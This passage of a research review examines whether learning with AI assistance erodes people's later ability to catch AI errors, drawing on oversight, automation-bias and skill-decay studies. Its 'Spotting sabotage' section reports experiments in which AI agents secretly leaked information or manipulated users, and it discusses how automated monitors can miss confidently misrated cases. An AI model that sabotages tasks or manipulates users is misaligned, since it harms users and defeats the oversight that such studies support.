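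That is far from the 15 percent in the statistics study. The engineering students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or electromagnetism, so they had more relevant knowledge. They also knew their task was to judge the solutions, whereas the statistics learners were trying to learn. Comparing the two studies can't show how much each difference matters. But Skitka's students missed events in the flight simulator that they were able to recognise, which suggests that the instruction to judge matters a lot.

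The engineering students also rejected 21 percent of the correct solutions. This was a minor problem in a survey where half the solutions were wrong, but it would be a serious one in ordinary use. A student who checked 100 pieces of feedback, seven of them wrong, with the same accuracy would reject about six of the wrong ones and 20 of the right ones. Three quarters of her objections would be mistaken, and she might soon stop objecting.

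Frequent AI users judged the solutions less accurately (a correlation of −0.36), which Deutsch and Oca interpret as weaker detection of AI errors. But 16 of the 22 wrong judgements in the survey were rejections of correct solutions, so frequent users may have been too suspicious rather than worse at spotting errors. The correlation is also very uncertain because the survey had only 38 students and four questions.

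Programming studies have a similar gap between the test and the job. The developers who learned the Trio library with AI did worst on debugging questions, which is the best experimental evidence that AI use during learning can weaken a skill needed for oversight. But developers answering a debugging question know there is an error to find, and the code is short. At work they review many changes, most of them fine, and the AI's explanation of each one may be misleading.

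An AI's explanation can hide its mistakes. Deutsch and Oca cite a study by Kabir and colleagues in which participants overlooked errors in ChatGPT's answers to programming questions in nearly 40 percent of cases. They often preferred ChatGPT's answers to correct human ones because the writing was clear and professional.

Someone who can't find a fault when a quiz tells her to look for it will rarely find it unprompted, unless a tool points it out. But her low score doesn't show how many faults she will miss at work, where she can run the code or ask a colleague. A reviewer who does well on the quiz may still miss faults at work because she isn't looking for them.

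### Accepting wrong suggestions

People often accept an AI's suggestion even when the AI's confidence in it is low. In *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* (Xu, Dahmani and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5-mini answered questions on subjects from general knowledge to long texts. Forty-six people recruited online then answered the questions where its confidence was lowest, after seeing its two most likely answers with a short explanation for each. They adopted a suggestion 77 percent of the time when the AI's main answer was right and 61 percent of the time when it was wrong.

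Of the 61 percent of people who adopted a suggestion when the AI's main answer was wrong, 22 percent still got the question right, presumably because they chose the AI's second suggestion and it was correct. People therefore ended up with a wrong answer from the AI in about 48 percent of the cases where its main answer was wrong.

The questions were also very hard. On the questions the AI got wrong, people answered 19 percent correctly without help and 25 percent with its suggestions, so the suggestions did no detectable harm overall. On the questions it got right, their accuracy rose from 44 to 61 percent. Xu and colleagues call this pattern overreliance because good suggestions helped people but wrong ones made no significant difference. The term is fair, but many of these people couldn't have found the answer anyway. The experiment is therefore weak evidence that competent people accept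 bad advice, and the researchers say that experts might do very differently.

The suggestions did the most harm when checking them was tedious. On some questions that most people got right without help, people given a wrong suggestion used it as a shortcut instead of working through the problem. This resembles automation bias in pilots and other trained operators. In interviews, Dhanorkar and colleagues found that experienced developers take shortcuts too.

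Policies often rely on people doing better than this. In 2022, Green reviewed 41 policies that require human oversight of government algorithms and concluded that people are largely unable to provide the oversight these policies require. Margondai and colleagues describe a meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, covering 106 experiments, which found that people working with an AI often did worse than the better of the two would have done alone. Most of those experiments used simpler systems than today's LLMs, and their results varied greatly.

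People do respond to errors once they know about them. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 American adults an AI tool's ten attempts to draw a diagram, of which one, three or five failed. The participants then bid for the chance to use the tool and earn 50 cents if it succeeded. The average bid fell from 27 cents after one failure to 21 cents after five.

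If the tool kept failing at the same rate, the chance to use it would be worth 45 cents after one failure and 25 cents after five. Bids fell much less than that, although success also depended on people's own instructions to the tool. The researchers told participants which attempts had failed, whereas a user who misses an AI's errors has no reason to become more careful.

### Help that makes up for some missing knowledge

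The right kind of help can let people with no special training improve on an AI that is more accurate than they are. *Human-AI Complementarity* (Jain, Bridgers and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind study, used 1,918 sentences written by Google's Gemini models. An AI fact-checker that searched the web judged 87.7 percent of them correctly. People recruited online, who were not screened for fact-checking skill, averaged 75.1 percent.

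The AI was much weaker on the 280 sentences where it had the least confidence. It got 60.5 percent of those right, compared with 71.3 percent for a majority vote of several people. Letting the people decide these sentences and the AI decide the rest raised overall accuracy to 89.3 percent. Giving the people some of the AI's research raised it to 91.3 percent, or about 167 wrong verdicts out of 1,918 sentences. The AI alone gave about 236.

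What the AI showed people made a large difference. Separate groups rated the difficult sentences with different kinds of help, and Jain and colleagues compared each group with people who had no help.

| What the AI showed | Effect when the AI was right | Effect when the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Search results only | No clear change | No clear change |
| Search results and selected quotations | More accurate | No clear change |
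| Its verdict only | More accurate | No clear change |
| Its verdict and confidence | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Its evidence, reasoning and verdict | More accurate | Less accurate |
| Two opposing arguments | No clear change | No clear change |

Showing quotations from web pages with the search results, and leaving people to decide what the evidence meant, worked best. The quotations raised accuracy from 71 to 79 percent on sentences the AI judged correctly and did not reduce it on sentences the AI misjudged. A complete argument with a verdict helped more when the AI was right but misled people when it was wrong. The opposing arguments did not have this problem, possibly because people ignored them.

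These results support the view that tools can replace some of the knowledge a reviewer would otherwise need. But the task suited this approach, because anyone who reads well can compare a sentence with a quotation from a reliable website, whereas a quotation from a manual may mean little to a code reviewer who can't program. The AI's confidence was also a good indicator of where it needed help.

The benefit didn't last as people got better at the task. In a later round, raters from the same pool averaged 82.7 percent without help. The quotations no longer made a significant difference, and showing the AI's full reasoning, verdict and confidence made people less accurate than they were alone.

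People therefore seem able to get better at fact-checking through practice, without first becoming experts in every subject they check. Some of the improvement may have come from weaker raters dropping out. If individual raters did improve, that would support teaching verification directly, at least for tasks like this one.

### Spotting sabotage

Xu and colleagues also tested people on a task close to what safety specialists do. Participants judged from transcripts whether AI agents doing office tasks had behaved suspiciously. Some of the agents had also secretly completed a harmful task, such as leaking information. A majority vote of the participants was right 42 percent of the time, compared with 58 percent for GPT-5-mini. Someone who called every agent suspicious would have been right about 67 percent of the time, because that share of the full set of transcripts contained successful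 sabotage.

The scoring may have been unfair to both. An agent that tried to sabotage the task and failed counted as innocent, so a person who noticed the attempt would have been marked wrong. The researchers also removed the agents' written reasoning because it would have made the sabotage too easy to spot, though specialists often have access to such reasoning.

The people and the AI caught different things. People recognised fraud that resembled everyday scams, while the AI was better at catching sabotage hidden in routine work, such as a payment of the wrong amount. In another set of transcripts, an AI tutor tried to manipulate its user, for example into clicking a suspicious link. People noticed attempts to extract personal details that the AI missed, and the AI detected technical threats that people missed. Combining the two could work well if someone knew which cases to give to people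 and which to the AI.

Across the three sets of transcripts about deception, GPT-5-mini was about as confident when it was wrong as when it was right, so its confidence did not help identify its errors. The fact-checking arrangement would fail here because it depends on the AI asking for help when it is likely to be wrong.

Breaking the problem into smaller questions also failed. For one conversation in which a tutor was trying to get the user to click a malicious link, the AI produced ten questions about gardening, the topic of the conversation, and none about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. With this method, people and the AI together got all the deception cases wrong, though the researchers tried it on only a few.

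Specialists have to use automated monitors because AI agents produce far more records than people can read. A monitor passes on the cases it flags as suspicious, so the specialist may never see a case that it confidently but wrongly rates as harmless. She needs to know her field both to judge the cases she receives and to test the monitor with sabotage she has planted herself. Planting sabotage requires knowing what it would look like in that field, and someone who never learned the field can't easily invent it.

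An ordinary user usually has no such monitor. If a chatbot gives her bad advice about a medicine, she will probably catch it only if it conflicts with something she knows or makes her suspicious enough to look it up. We can learn more from these studies about ordinary users than about specialists. Xu and colleagues' participants had evaluated AI models before, but they weren't experts in the subjects or in AI sabotage.

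### Checking alone after a period of AI help

The question is whether learners can catch errors later, so the most relevant studies test people without AI after they have used it for a while. Rani and colleagues (2025), in *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation*, followed people for four weeks as they discussed true and false content with an AI. Their accuracy was 21 percentage points higher during the discussions. But when they judged new items alone immediately afterwards, their accuracy declined over the weeks and was down 15.3 points by the fourth, mostly because they got worse at recognising fake content.

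A temporary drop in effort after using the AI, as in the fraction experiments, fits this result better than a loss of skill. If people had lost the ability to recognise fakes, their accuracy before each discussion should have fallen too, but it didn't change significantly over the four weeks.

The unchanged scores also show no sign that four weeks of explanations taught people to recognise fakes. We can't tell whether the AI kept them from learning, because no group practised alone for the four weeks. Trattner (2026) points out in *Epistemic Transfer in AI-Assisted Verification* that without this comparison, it is also hard to blame the AI for the decline after the discussions, which may simply have been due to boredom.

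Trattner cites an experiment by Karny and colleagues in which people made a series of decisions with AI help. Afterwards they showed no detectable loss of skill, but no detectable learning either. In another experiment, by DeVerna and colleagues, fallible fact-checks by an LLM could make people worse at telling true headlines from false ones while they were using the AI. This shows that the assistance could fail, but not what people could do later.

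Trattner's paper proposes a protocol to separate these effects. Researchers would randomly assign people to one of four kinds of practice:

- seeing an AI's verdict on a claim before making their own judgement
- seeing the evidence and making a judgement before the AI reveals its verdict
- checking similar claims without AI
- doing something unrelated for the same amount of time.

One to two weeks later, everyone would judge new claims without AI. The epistemic transfer effect is the difference between two groups' average scores on that delayed test:

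*transfer effect = delayed score after one kind of practice − delayed score after another*

A separate measure, the tool-removal cost, comes from a test straight after practice in which some people, chosen at random, have the AI and others don't:

*tool-removal cost = immediate score with AI − immediate score without AI*

Despite its name, this second number doesn't measure lost skill. A large value can simply mean that the AI is very good.

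In Trattner's hypothetical example, people score 70 percent on the delayed test after practising with AI, 70 percent after practising alone and 60 percent after no practice. Practising with AI has therefore taught them as much as practising alone. Immediately after practice, people score 20 points higher with the AI than without it. A researcher who measured only that difference might wrongly conclude that the AI had made them dependent.

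If those who practised with AI had scored 63 percent instead, they would still have learned more than people who had no practice, but they would be seven points behind people who practised alone. The claim about learners predicts this second gap, so both comparison groups are necessary. Trattner also warns that a difference that isn't statistically significant doesn't prove that two kinds of practice are equally good.

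The protocol doesn't yet test the whole claim. Its participants judge statements about subjects such as health or politics, whereas a code reviewer has to catch faults in an AI's work. Trattner does recommend mixing right and wrong AI advice when error detection matters, and running longer follow-ups for professional or educational use. A brief example in the paper, from a study with two rounds of testing, was inconclusive.

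None of the studies described here randomly assigned people to different ways of learning a subject and later tested whether they caught an AI's errors in that subject. Shen and Tamkin came closest, but the developers in their study took the quiz immediately and had no AI-written work to review.

Until someone runs such a study, researchers can only estimate the size of the effect on oversight by combining separate results. As a rough illustration, suppose delegation lowers competence by 0.20 SD, as in the best-controlled fraction experiment. Suppose also that the correlation of 0.39 from Zurich is causal and applies to catching errors as well as to directing an AI. People who delegated would then be about 0.08 SD worse at oversight, which would be hard to notice. If delegation instead lowered competence by 0.84 SD, the loss in mathematics from the Chinese school records, they would be about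 0.33 SD worse. The true effect could lie outside this range, because a student who delegated a whole course might lack the one piece of knowledge needed to catch a particular fault.

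## A model of checking ability that goes unpractised

No study has followed people's ability to catch AI errors over several years, but researchers can model how that ability would change under stated assumptions. Gan and Gan model an organisation whose staff review work with the help of an automated checker and have to find errors on their own when it stops working. They chose their numbers to illustrate the argument and didn't estimate them from data, so the results are consequences of the assumptions, not forecasts.

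### Hits, false alarms and d'

Suppose a reviewer sees 100 faulty changes and 100 sound ones. Her hit rate is the share of faulty changes she flags, and her false-alarm rate is the share of sound changes she flags. The hit rate means little on its own, since she could reach 100 percent by flagging everything. Psychologists therefore combine the two rates into a sensitivity index called d' ("d prime"):

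*d' = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)*

The function z turns a percentage into a position on a bell curve, counted in standard deviations from the middle. 50 percent becomes 0, 84 percent becomes 1, 16 percent becomes −1 and 5 percent becomes −1.645. A reviewer who flags 84 percent of the faulty changes and 16 percent of the sound ones has a d' of 1 − (−1) = 2. A colleague who flags 50 percent of the faulty changes and only about 2 percent of the sound ones also has a d' of about 2. They are about equally good at telling faulty changes from sound ones, but the colleague wants more evidence before she flags a change.

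The engineering students who judged GPT-5.1's solutions rejected 92 percent of the wrong ones and 21 percent of the right ones, which gives a d' of about 2.2. They caught so many wrong solutions partly because they rejected solutions readily, including right ones. With the same d' and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, they would have caught about 71 percent of the wrong solutions.

Gan and Gan hold the false-alarm rate at 5 percent in their main illustration. They score error detection as the square of d', because separate sources of evidence add up on that scale in their model. For example, a person who scores 2.71 alone reaches 8.96 with a checker that scores 6.25, and catches 91 percent of errors instead of 50 percent. People without training in the task have a baseline score of 0.25 and catch about 13 percent of errors. Below, "ability" means what training and practice add to that baseline.

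### What survives and what practice adds

Ability changes from one period to the next by a simple rule:

*y(t+1) = q × y(t) + u(t)*

Here y(t) is ability in period t, q is the share of ability that remains in the next period, and u(t) is what practice and training add. If q is 0.9, someone with an ability of 4 keeps 3.6, and practice that adds 0.5 brings her to 4.1. If u is the same every period, ability settles at u ÷ (1 − q), where gains equal losses.

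The rule covers both skill decay, when an expert stops practising, and failure to acquire skill, when a beginner's practice never adds much. But it can't be used to test the oversight link, because y is defined as the ability to catch errors. It also leaves out automation bias, so reviewers in the model always make full use of the information from the checker.

### A better checker and a weaker fallback

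Gan and Gan compare three organisations that differ only in how good their checker is. In each period, an organisation decides how much routine work its staff do by hand and how much extra training they get. Working by hand gives staff practice but is slower than using AI. The organisation weighs the slower work and the extra training against the harm from missed errors, all of which it bears, and it knows that 15 percent of its staff's ability disappears each period. The checker is unavailable a fifth of the time, in spells averaging about eight periods.

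The table shows each organisation after its checker has worked without interruption for a long time, and then what happens when the checker fails.

| Checker | Routine work kept for practice | Detection while the checker works | When it first fails | Five periods later | Ten periods later |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weakest | 100% | 86.8% | 75.0% | 77.1% | 77.8% |
| Middle | 31% | 91.1% | 50.0% | 69.7% | 74.6% |
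| Strongest | 0% | 99.3% | 21.5% | 62.6% | 71.5% |

With the strongest checker, the organisation gives up routine practice and keeps only a little training. When the checker fails, the organisation's staff catch 21.5 percent of errors, not many more than untrained people would. They regain most of their lost checking ability within ten periods, but only because retraining starts at once and takes effect in the next period.

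Over the long run, this organisation misses 8.8 percent of all errors, compared with 15.0 percent for the organisation with the weakest checker, and its total costs are lower. During interruptions, however, it misses 41.3 percent, compared with 23.0 percent for the other. Whether that is acceptable depends on what an error during an interruption would do. Guaranteeing at least 50 percent detection at all times would raise the organisation's costs by about 15 percent. It could also accept more false alarms when the checker fails. At a false-alarm rate of 20 percent, its staff would catch 50.6 percent of errors straight away but would also stop a fifth of the sound work.

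An organisation that bears only part of the harm from missed errors keeps less checking ability. With the middle checker, one that bears 30 percent of the harm detects 23 percent of errors when the checker first fails, compared with 50 percent for one that bears it all. A student has even less reason to keep practising for such failures, since the errors she may miss in a future job will mostly harm other people.

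### Why better help makes skill worth less

Organisations with better checkers practise less because evidence has diminishing returns in the model. Without a checker, raising ability from 1 to 2 lifts detection from 30 to 44 percent. The same improvement lifts it from 59 to 68 percent when the weakest checker is working, and from 99.4 to 99.6 percent when the strongest one is. The improvement costs the same each time, so an organisation with the strongest checker would pay for it almost entirely to protect against interruptions.

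This doesn't hold for every tool. A security scanner that prints a long list of possible problems may help an expert a lot but only confuse a beginner, and then a better scanner makes expertise more valuable. *The Augmentation Trap* (Caosun and Aral, 2026) includes this difference in a model of workers who use AI. Some of the AI's help is the same for every user, as when it fills in a template. The rest grows with the user's skill, as when a veteran consultant knows which questions to ask. The more the help depends on skill, the more value skill keeps when workers use AI heavily.

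Skill still declines in their model because AI use replaces practice. A worker who uses AI for half of her work ends up with half of her potential skill, whichever kind of help she gets. The size of the decline also depends on who decides how much she uses AI. In one example, a worker planning a ten-year career would use AI for 14 percent of her work and keep 86 percent of her potential skill. A manager who expects to stay three years would set her use at 26 percent, which leaves her with about 75 percent.

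Skill also keeps its value if people are needed only when the AI fails, because the AI isn't helping at those times. Singh, Ghosh and Dai (2026) study this case in *Managing the Human Fallback*, and distinguish an AI's capability (the quality of its output when it works) from its reliability (how often it works). Greater reliability reduces the need for a human fallback. But workers in their model learn most from a system that usually works and occasionally fails, so a firm may involve its staff most when reliability is intermediate.

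In the model, if workers can't change jobs, the firm gives the most hands-on work to its least skilled staff, who have the most to learn, so a weak junior programmer could still get practice. If workers can change jobs, the firm may favour more skilled workers, who are attracted to jobs that build their skills further.

Gan and Gan identify another exception, when reviewers must flag fewer than about 2.3 percent of sound items. With a limit this strict, a little evidence rarely justifies an objection. A reviewer's skill and a weak checker can then make each other more useful, because together they provide enough evidence to act on. But a better checker still reduces investment in skill if it can catch at least half of the errors without expert help.

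### Retraining that arrives too late

In the main illustration, training takes effect after one period. Real training often takes longer, so Gan and Gan work through an example in which it takes four. An organisation needs an ability of 1 to meet its target, and 90 percent of ability carries over from each period to the next. Suppose the checker fails when ability is exactly 1. Retraining begins immediately, but ability falls to 0.90, then 0.81, then 0.729 before the training has any effect.

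To stay at 1 or above until then, the organisation has to start with 1 ÷ 0.9³, or about 1.372, which is 37 percent more ability than the target requires. It can start with less if training already under way will finish in time, or if checking by hand during the interruption keeps the staff in practice. It may also be able to postpone the decisions that need checking.

### Ana and Ben under the same rule

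Gan and Gan don't apply their rule to students, but a hypothetical example on their scale shows what it would imply for them. Ana writes her own programs in the course, which adds 0.5 to her ability each period, the same gain as full practice in their main illustration. Ben delegates most of his work and gains 0.1 each period. Both keep 90 percent of their ability from one period to the next.

Ana's ability levels off at 0.5 ÷ 0.1 = 5, and Ben's at 0.1 ÷ 0.1 = 1. With the baseline of 0.25 and a false-alarm rate of 5 percent, Ana would catch about 74 percent of errors without help, and Ben about 30 percent. Catching half of the errors requires an ability of 2.46. If both start from zero, Ana passes that level in the seventh period, while Ben never reaches it at his rate of practice.

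Delegating only part of the work does much less harm. If learning is proportional to the work done by hand, a student who delegates half her work gains 0.25 a period and levels off at 2.5. She would catch about half of the errors, far fewer than Ana but far more than Ben.

Now suppose Ana takes a job in which she only approves AI-written code, so her practice stops completely. Her ability falls from 5 to 4.5, then to 4.05, and drops below 2.46 in the seventh period. If retraining takes four periods to work, her employer has to start it much sooner. Her ability would need to be about 3.37 (1.372 times 2.46) when the retraining begins, and it falls below that in the fourth period, when she would still be catching more than half of the errors.

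How many years this takes depends on the length of a period. At a survival rate of 0.9, ability halves in about six and a half periods. In the meta-analysis of procedural skills, people lost half their gains in accuracy in about six and a half months, so a period might be roughly a month, though that research measured different skills on a different scale.

The example also matters for the persistence link, because under this rule a difference from the course lasts only if Ana and Ben go on to practise different amounts. If they practise the same amount, the gap in their ability shrinks by 10 percent each period, whatever that amount is. With plenty of practice, Ben catches up, and he passes 2.46 in the fifth period if he gains 0.5 each time. If neither of them practises, the gap closes because Ana forgets.

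That conclusion is probably too strong, because the rule doesn't account for relearning. If Ana's ability fell to 1, the rule would apply to her just as it does to Ben, although she would probably relearn the skill faster than he could learn it.

### When weaker learners delegate more

That example held Ben's amount of practice fixed, but a student who finds the exercises hard has more reason to delegate them, and delegating leaves her weaker for the next ones. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models this loop by tracking a learner's skill and the share of tasks she delegates. Her skill grows when she works alone and decays when she delegates. She delegates more whenever the AI's work is better than hers, and less whenever it is worse.

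This loop has two stable outcomes, one in which the learner is highly skilled and works alone, and one in which she is unskilled and delegates everything. Small differences in her starting skill or initial reliance on AI can determine which one she reaches. If the share she delegates is fixed instead, she ends up at the same skill level wherever she starts. The two outcomes therefore arise only because the model assumes she adjusts how much she delegates in response to results.

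A better AI makes the bad outcome more likely, because more learners start out producing worse work than the AI does. It also makes the problem harder to notice. These learners may do better work with the AI at first, but at some point they fall behind where they would have been without it, and that can take longer when the AI is more capable.

Huang and Vishnoi's learner cares only about the quality of her current work. Many students also have a supervised exam to pass, which gives them a reason to value their own skill. Adding a penalty for delegation to the model, to represent reasons like this, lets more learners reach the good outcome. If learners can learn something from the AI's answers, their skill in the bad outcome rises above zero, but that outcome doesn't disappear.

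Caosun and Aral find a similar split when AI helps weak workers much more than strong ones. In one example, workers who start below a third of their potential eventually lose all their skill, while the others reach their full potential. Whoever sets the amount of AI use foresees this loss but accepts it in exchange for higher output now. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar (2026), in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, similarly find that sufficiently accurate AI advice can cause a whole society's shared general knowledge to disappear.

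The credibility of such dramatic results depends on the assumptions behind them. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) treats AI help and human effort as perfect substitutes, so more help means less effort and less skill. Evidence that some students learn more with AI can't count against this result, because the model excludes that possibility. In *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution*, Jolakoski, Trajanov and colleagues (2026) allow AI either to strengthen or to weaken people's reasoning and knowledge. The outcome depends on the model's parameters, and they say existing studies leave the long-run effects unresolved.

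*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) predicts that people who become dependent on AI will find it almost impossible to recover. This follows from the paper's assumption that learning a skill requires already having some of it, so that someone near zero hardly learns even with full practice. That assumption is a strange one to apply to students, because most people in a first programming course begin near zero and many of them learn to program.

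### What nobody has measured

Park and colleagues also try to estimate how fast people lose skills by fitting a forgetting rate to one result from each of four fields. The rates are 4.7 percent per session for the Turkish mathematics students, 2 percent per week for the Polish colonoscopy doctors, 1 percent per month for people who navigate by GPS and 0.2 percent per month for pilots. Adjusting one rate to match one observed decline would work for almost any decline, so the fits don't test the model. Park and colleagues acknowledge that the fits have "zero degrees of freedom".

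Another problem with the figure for the Turkish students is that their low exam scores are evidence that they failed to acquire a skill, and a forgetting rate can't be calculated from that. Similarly, Park and colleagues treat a 38 percent failure rate among pilots as a 38 percent loss of ability, although a pilot can fail a test after losing only a little ability.

So nobody has measured q for people who learned a subject with an LLM. Nor has anyone measured how much a month of delegated homework adds to their ability to catch errors, compared with a month of writing programs by hand or working with a guarded tutor. Nobody knows how long they would take to retrain, or how strongly doing badly pushes them to delegate more. Without these quantities, the rule can't show whether Ben's position is common. Errors may also become harder to spot as LLMs improve, which would lower everyone's detection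 rate even if their knowledge stayed the same.

Fan (2026), in *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation*, explains why these measurements are missing. Records from AI companies cover millions of conversations, mostly in skilled work, but they show people using skills they already have and don't include later tests of those people without AI. Controlled experiments do test people without AI, but with about a thousand participants at most. Fan calls this the stock–formation gap, because researchers can observe people using existing skills (the stock) far better than they can observe people forming new ones.

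Fan's framework describes what to measure but doesn't predict how skill will change. None of the studies Fan reviewed linked people's conversations with a general-purpose chatbot to their own later unaided performance on a large scale. Fan tried to use a public dataset of 181 students' AI conversations and grades. The students scored much higher on assignments than on supervised exams, but the assignments and exams also differed in format, timing and stakes, so the gap couldn't be attributed to AI.

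Measuring q would take a lot of testing. Gan and Gan suggest planting known errors in otherwise correct work, then testing the same people repeatedly and recording how much they practise between tests. In their example, a test with 100 faulty and 100 sound cases measures the square of d' with a standard error of about 0.8, while a group with an ability of 2.46 loses 0.37 in a period without practice. A single test of that size could probably distinguish Ana from Ben at the end of the course, but it couldn't reliably detect what Ana loses in her first period on the job.

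## Trials of ways to keep the skill

If people can use an LLM and still learn as much as they would without it, the loss comes from how they use it rather than from the technology itself. Guarded tutors prevented most of the loss in the Turkish trial by withholding answers, but a student at home can open ChatGPT instead. Other measures leave the AI available and try to change how people use it, though researchers have tested only a few of these on learners. A measure may preserve the ability to do a task, the ability to catch errors in someone else's work, or both, and someone must have a reason to pay for it.

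### Feedback on how much the AI did

*Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) tested whether people copy fewer answers when they can see how much of the work the AI has been doing. In August 2026, a sample of 704 UK adults practised ten fraction problems and then solved six new ones without AI. Most practised with an LLM assistant that offered guidance and gave the full answer only on request.

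After each practice problem, some participants saw a short message that an LLM had written from their own chat record. It described how they had used the assistant, what that meant for their practice and what to notice on the next problems. It did not tell them to ask for less help. Other participants earned points, which had no cash value, for each correct answer. They got ten points if they had reached the answer alone or with guidance, five if they had asked for an intermediate result, and one if they had asked for the full answer.

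| How people practised | Problems on which they asked for the full answer | Score on the unaided test |
|---|---|---|
| Without AI | – | 65% |
| With AI only | 18% | 62% |
| With AI and feedback | 13% | 67% |
| With AI and points | 15% | 58% |
| With AI, feedback and points | 10% | 64% |

Feedback roughly halved the odds of asking for a full answer (odds ratio 0.47) and raised the odds of solving a test problem by about half (odds ratio 1.51). The two groups with feedback averaged about 65.5 percent on the test and the two AI groups without it about 60 percent, a gap of roughly 0.17 SD. The points had no significant effect on either outcome. People who could earn them used the assistant less for everything, and Maier and colleagues suggest that the points discouraged AI use without helping people judge which kind of help they needed.

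The evidence for feedback is weaker than the odds ratios suggest. Maier and colleagues predicted the direction of both effects, so they used one-sided tests (p = 0.026 and p = 0.030). With two-sided tests, both results would narrowly miss the usual 0.05 threshold.

There was also little lost learning to restore. People who had the AI and no feedback scored only three points below those who practised without AI, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.24). Fewer than 40 percent of them ever asked for a full answer. In Liu and colleagues' second fraction experiment, by contrast, 61 percent of the AI users said they had mainly used it to get answers. Maier and colleagues suspect that having to ask explicitly for a full answer put people off. If so, an assistant that offers guidance first might prevent much of the harm, though a comparison between two separate experiments can't establish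 that.

Feedback seems to have worked by interrupting a habit. About the same share of people asked for at least one full answer with or without feedback. But right after asking for one, people asked for the next one too 56 percent of the time with feedback and 70 percent without it.

Nobody knows whether the gain lasts, because everyone took the test straight after practising. Students might also stop reading the messages after a week. The experiment measured only the ability to do fractions, not the ability to catch an AI's errors. Such messages would cost an AI company very little, but it has little commercial reason to remind customers that they are using its product too much. A school that chooses its students' assistant has a better reason to want these reminders.

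### Answering before the AI does

Another approach makes people commit to an answer before they see the AI's. Designs like this are called cognitive forcing functions because they interrupt quick judgements and push people to think. They come from fields such as medicine, where doctors use checklists and pauses before a diagnosis.

Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested three alternatives to showing AI advice immediately, with 199 people recruited online. Participants looked at photographs of meals, picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrates and chose a replacement with a similar flavour. A simulated AI gave advice that was wrong on a quarter of the questions. Some people saw the advice and an explanation at once. Others had to answer before seeing the advice and could then revise, had to wait 30 seconds for it, or saw it only if they clicked a button.

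When the AI was wrong, people who saw its advice immediately chose the ingredient it suggested 64 percent of the time. With the forcing designs, that fell to 48 percent. Correct choices rose from 8 to 27 percent, but people with no AI chose correctly 49 percent of the time on the same questions. The forcing designs restored a little under half of the accuracy lost to the bad advice. These figures pool the three designs, which didn't differ significantly, so they don't show that answering first works better than waiting.

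Across all the questions, however, people with forcing designs found the right ingredient 57 percent of the time, compared with 56 percent for people who saw the advice at once. A 19-point gain on the quarter of questions where the AI was wrong should have raised the overall score by nearly five points, so people with forcing designs probably did somewhat worse when the AI was right. An overseer might accept that trade because their job is to catch the AI's mistakes, but a manager who looks only at average accuracy would see almost no benefit.

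People also found the forcing designs more complex. Those who liked and trusted the system least tended to do best when the AI was wrong, so a company that chose its design by customer ratings could easily pick the wrong one. Too much interruption can harm performance, according to *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026). Answering first takes as long as doing the task, which for a code reviewer could use up most of the time the AI was supposed to save.

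Forcing designs don't always work, either. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three forcing designs failed to reduce bias from AI advice in psychiatric judgements of violence risk, particularly among people who don't enjoy effortful thinking. It also cites five studies in which explanations reduced over-reliance only when checking the AI took less effort than solving the problem. This suggests that competence matters, because someone who can program can often check a function faster than she could write it, while someone who never learned may find both equally hard.

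Answering before seeing the AI's recommendation may help a person catch an error in that answer without making her better at catching later ones. In three experiments by Gajos and Mamykina in 2022, also about nutrients in meals, people who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation and explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI gave an explanation without a recommendation, and when a correct explanation followed their own answer.

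### Learning by checking

*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) tries to explain when working with an assistant builds judgement. According to the theory, people learn mainly from the checks they make themselves. Suppose an advertisement claims that a sports drink helps adults who rarely exercise, but the only evidence is a trial in trained athletes. A student can copy the AI's verdict that the evidence is insufficient, or she can ask whether the people in the trial resemble the people in the claim. Only asking the question counts as a check, even if she gets the answer wrong.

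A teacher can make the check unavoidable by asking which change to the trial would alter the verdict, since the AI's verdict doesn't contain the answer. Otherwise, the student is more likely to check if she doubts the AI. Trattner assumes that her doubt depends on what she has heard about the AI and what she has seen it do:

*perceived reliability = (κ × stated reliability + correct verdicts seen) ÷ (κ + all verdicts seen)*

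κ is the weight she gives the statement, measured in verdicts. If she hears that the AI is right 80 percent of the time, she might give that the weight of ten verdicts. After she sees ten correct verdicts, her estimate rises to (8 + 10) ÷ 20, or 90 percent, and she checks less often. By this reasoning, an assistant that is always right could teach her less than one that sometimes errs. Trattner calls this the accuracy paradox.

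The theory has no supporting data yet. Trattner simulated it with 1,000 sets of assumed values and tested the simulated people 90 days after practice.

| Practice | Claims checked | Later accuracy compared with the first row |
|---|---|---|
| Copyable task, AI always right | 16% | – |
| Copyable task, AI always right but said to err | 40% | +2.4 points |
| Copyable task, AI errs and is said to | 57% | +3.6 points |
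| Task that requires a check, AI always right | 100% | +5.8 points |

The order of these gains follows from the assumptions, and their size depends on values that nobody has measured. Trattner estimates that a test would need about 530 people in each group to rule out an effect of doubt as small as two points when the task already requires a check.

Checking takes knowledge, and Trattner accepts that novices may gain little from an assistant's errors unless someone explains them. Trattner's theory therefore covers only practice in which a correct explanation from a source other than the assistant follows every claim. Ordinary chatbot use doesn't provide such explanations. The statistics learners whose chatbot made planted errors had to find those errors themselves, and most didn't. Trattner also excludes everyday oversight from the theory, because errors there can go unnoticed.

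Trattner assumes that people learn little from reading an explanation if they haven't made a check first. That is doubtful for novices, who often learn well from worked examples, but the trial in *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) gives the assumption some support. An LLM tutor coached learners through correcting their own mistakes, and they reached the right answer after 131 of 206 errors. On later questions about the same skills, they scored 9 percentage points higher (0.24 SD) than learners who had only received explanations. Explaining the correct answer helped no more than stating it.

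The 9-point result is borderline (p = 0.048), the researchers had predicted no benefit, and the advantage didn't extend beyond the skills people had practised. The learners were also correcting their own errors, which may be easier to learn from than an AI's.

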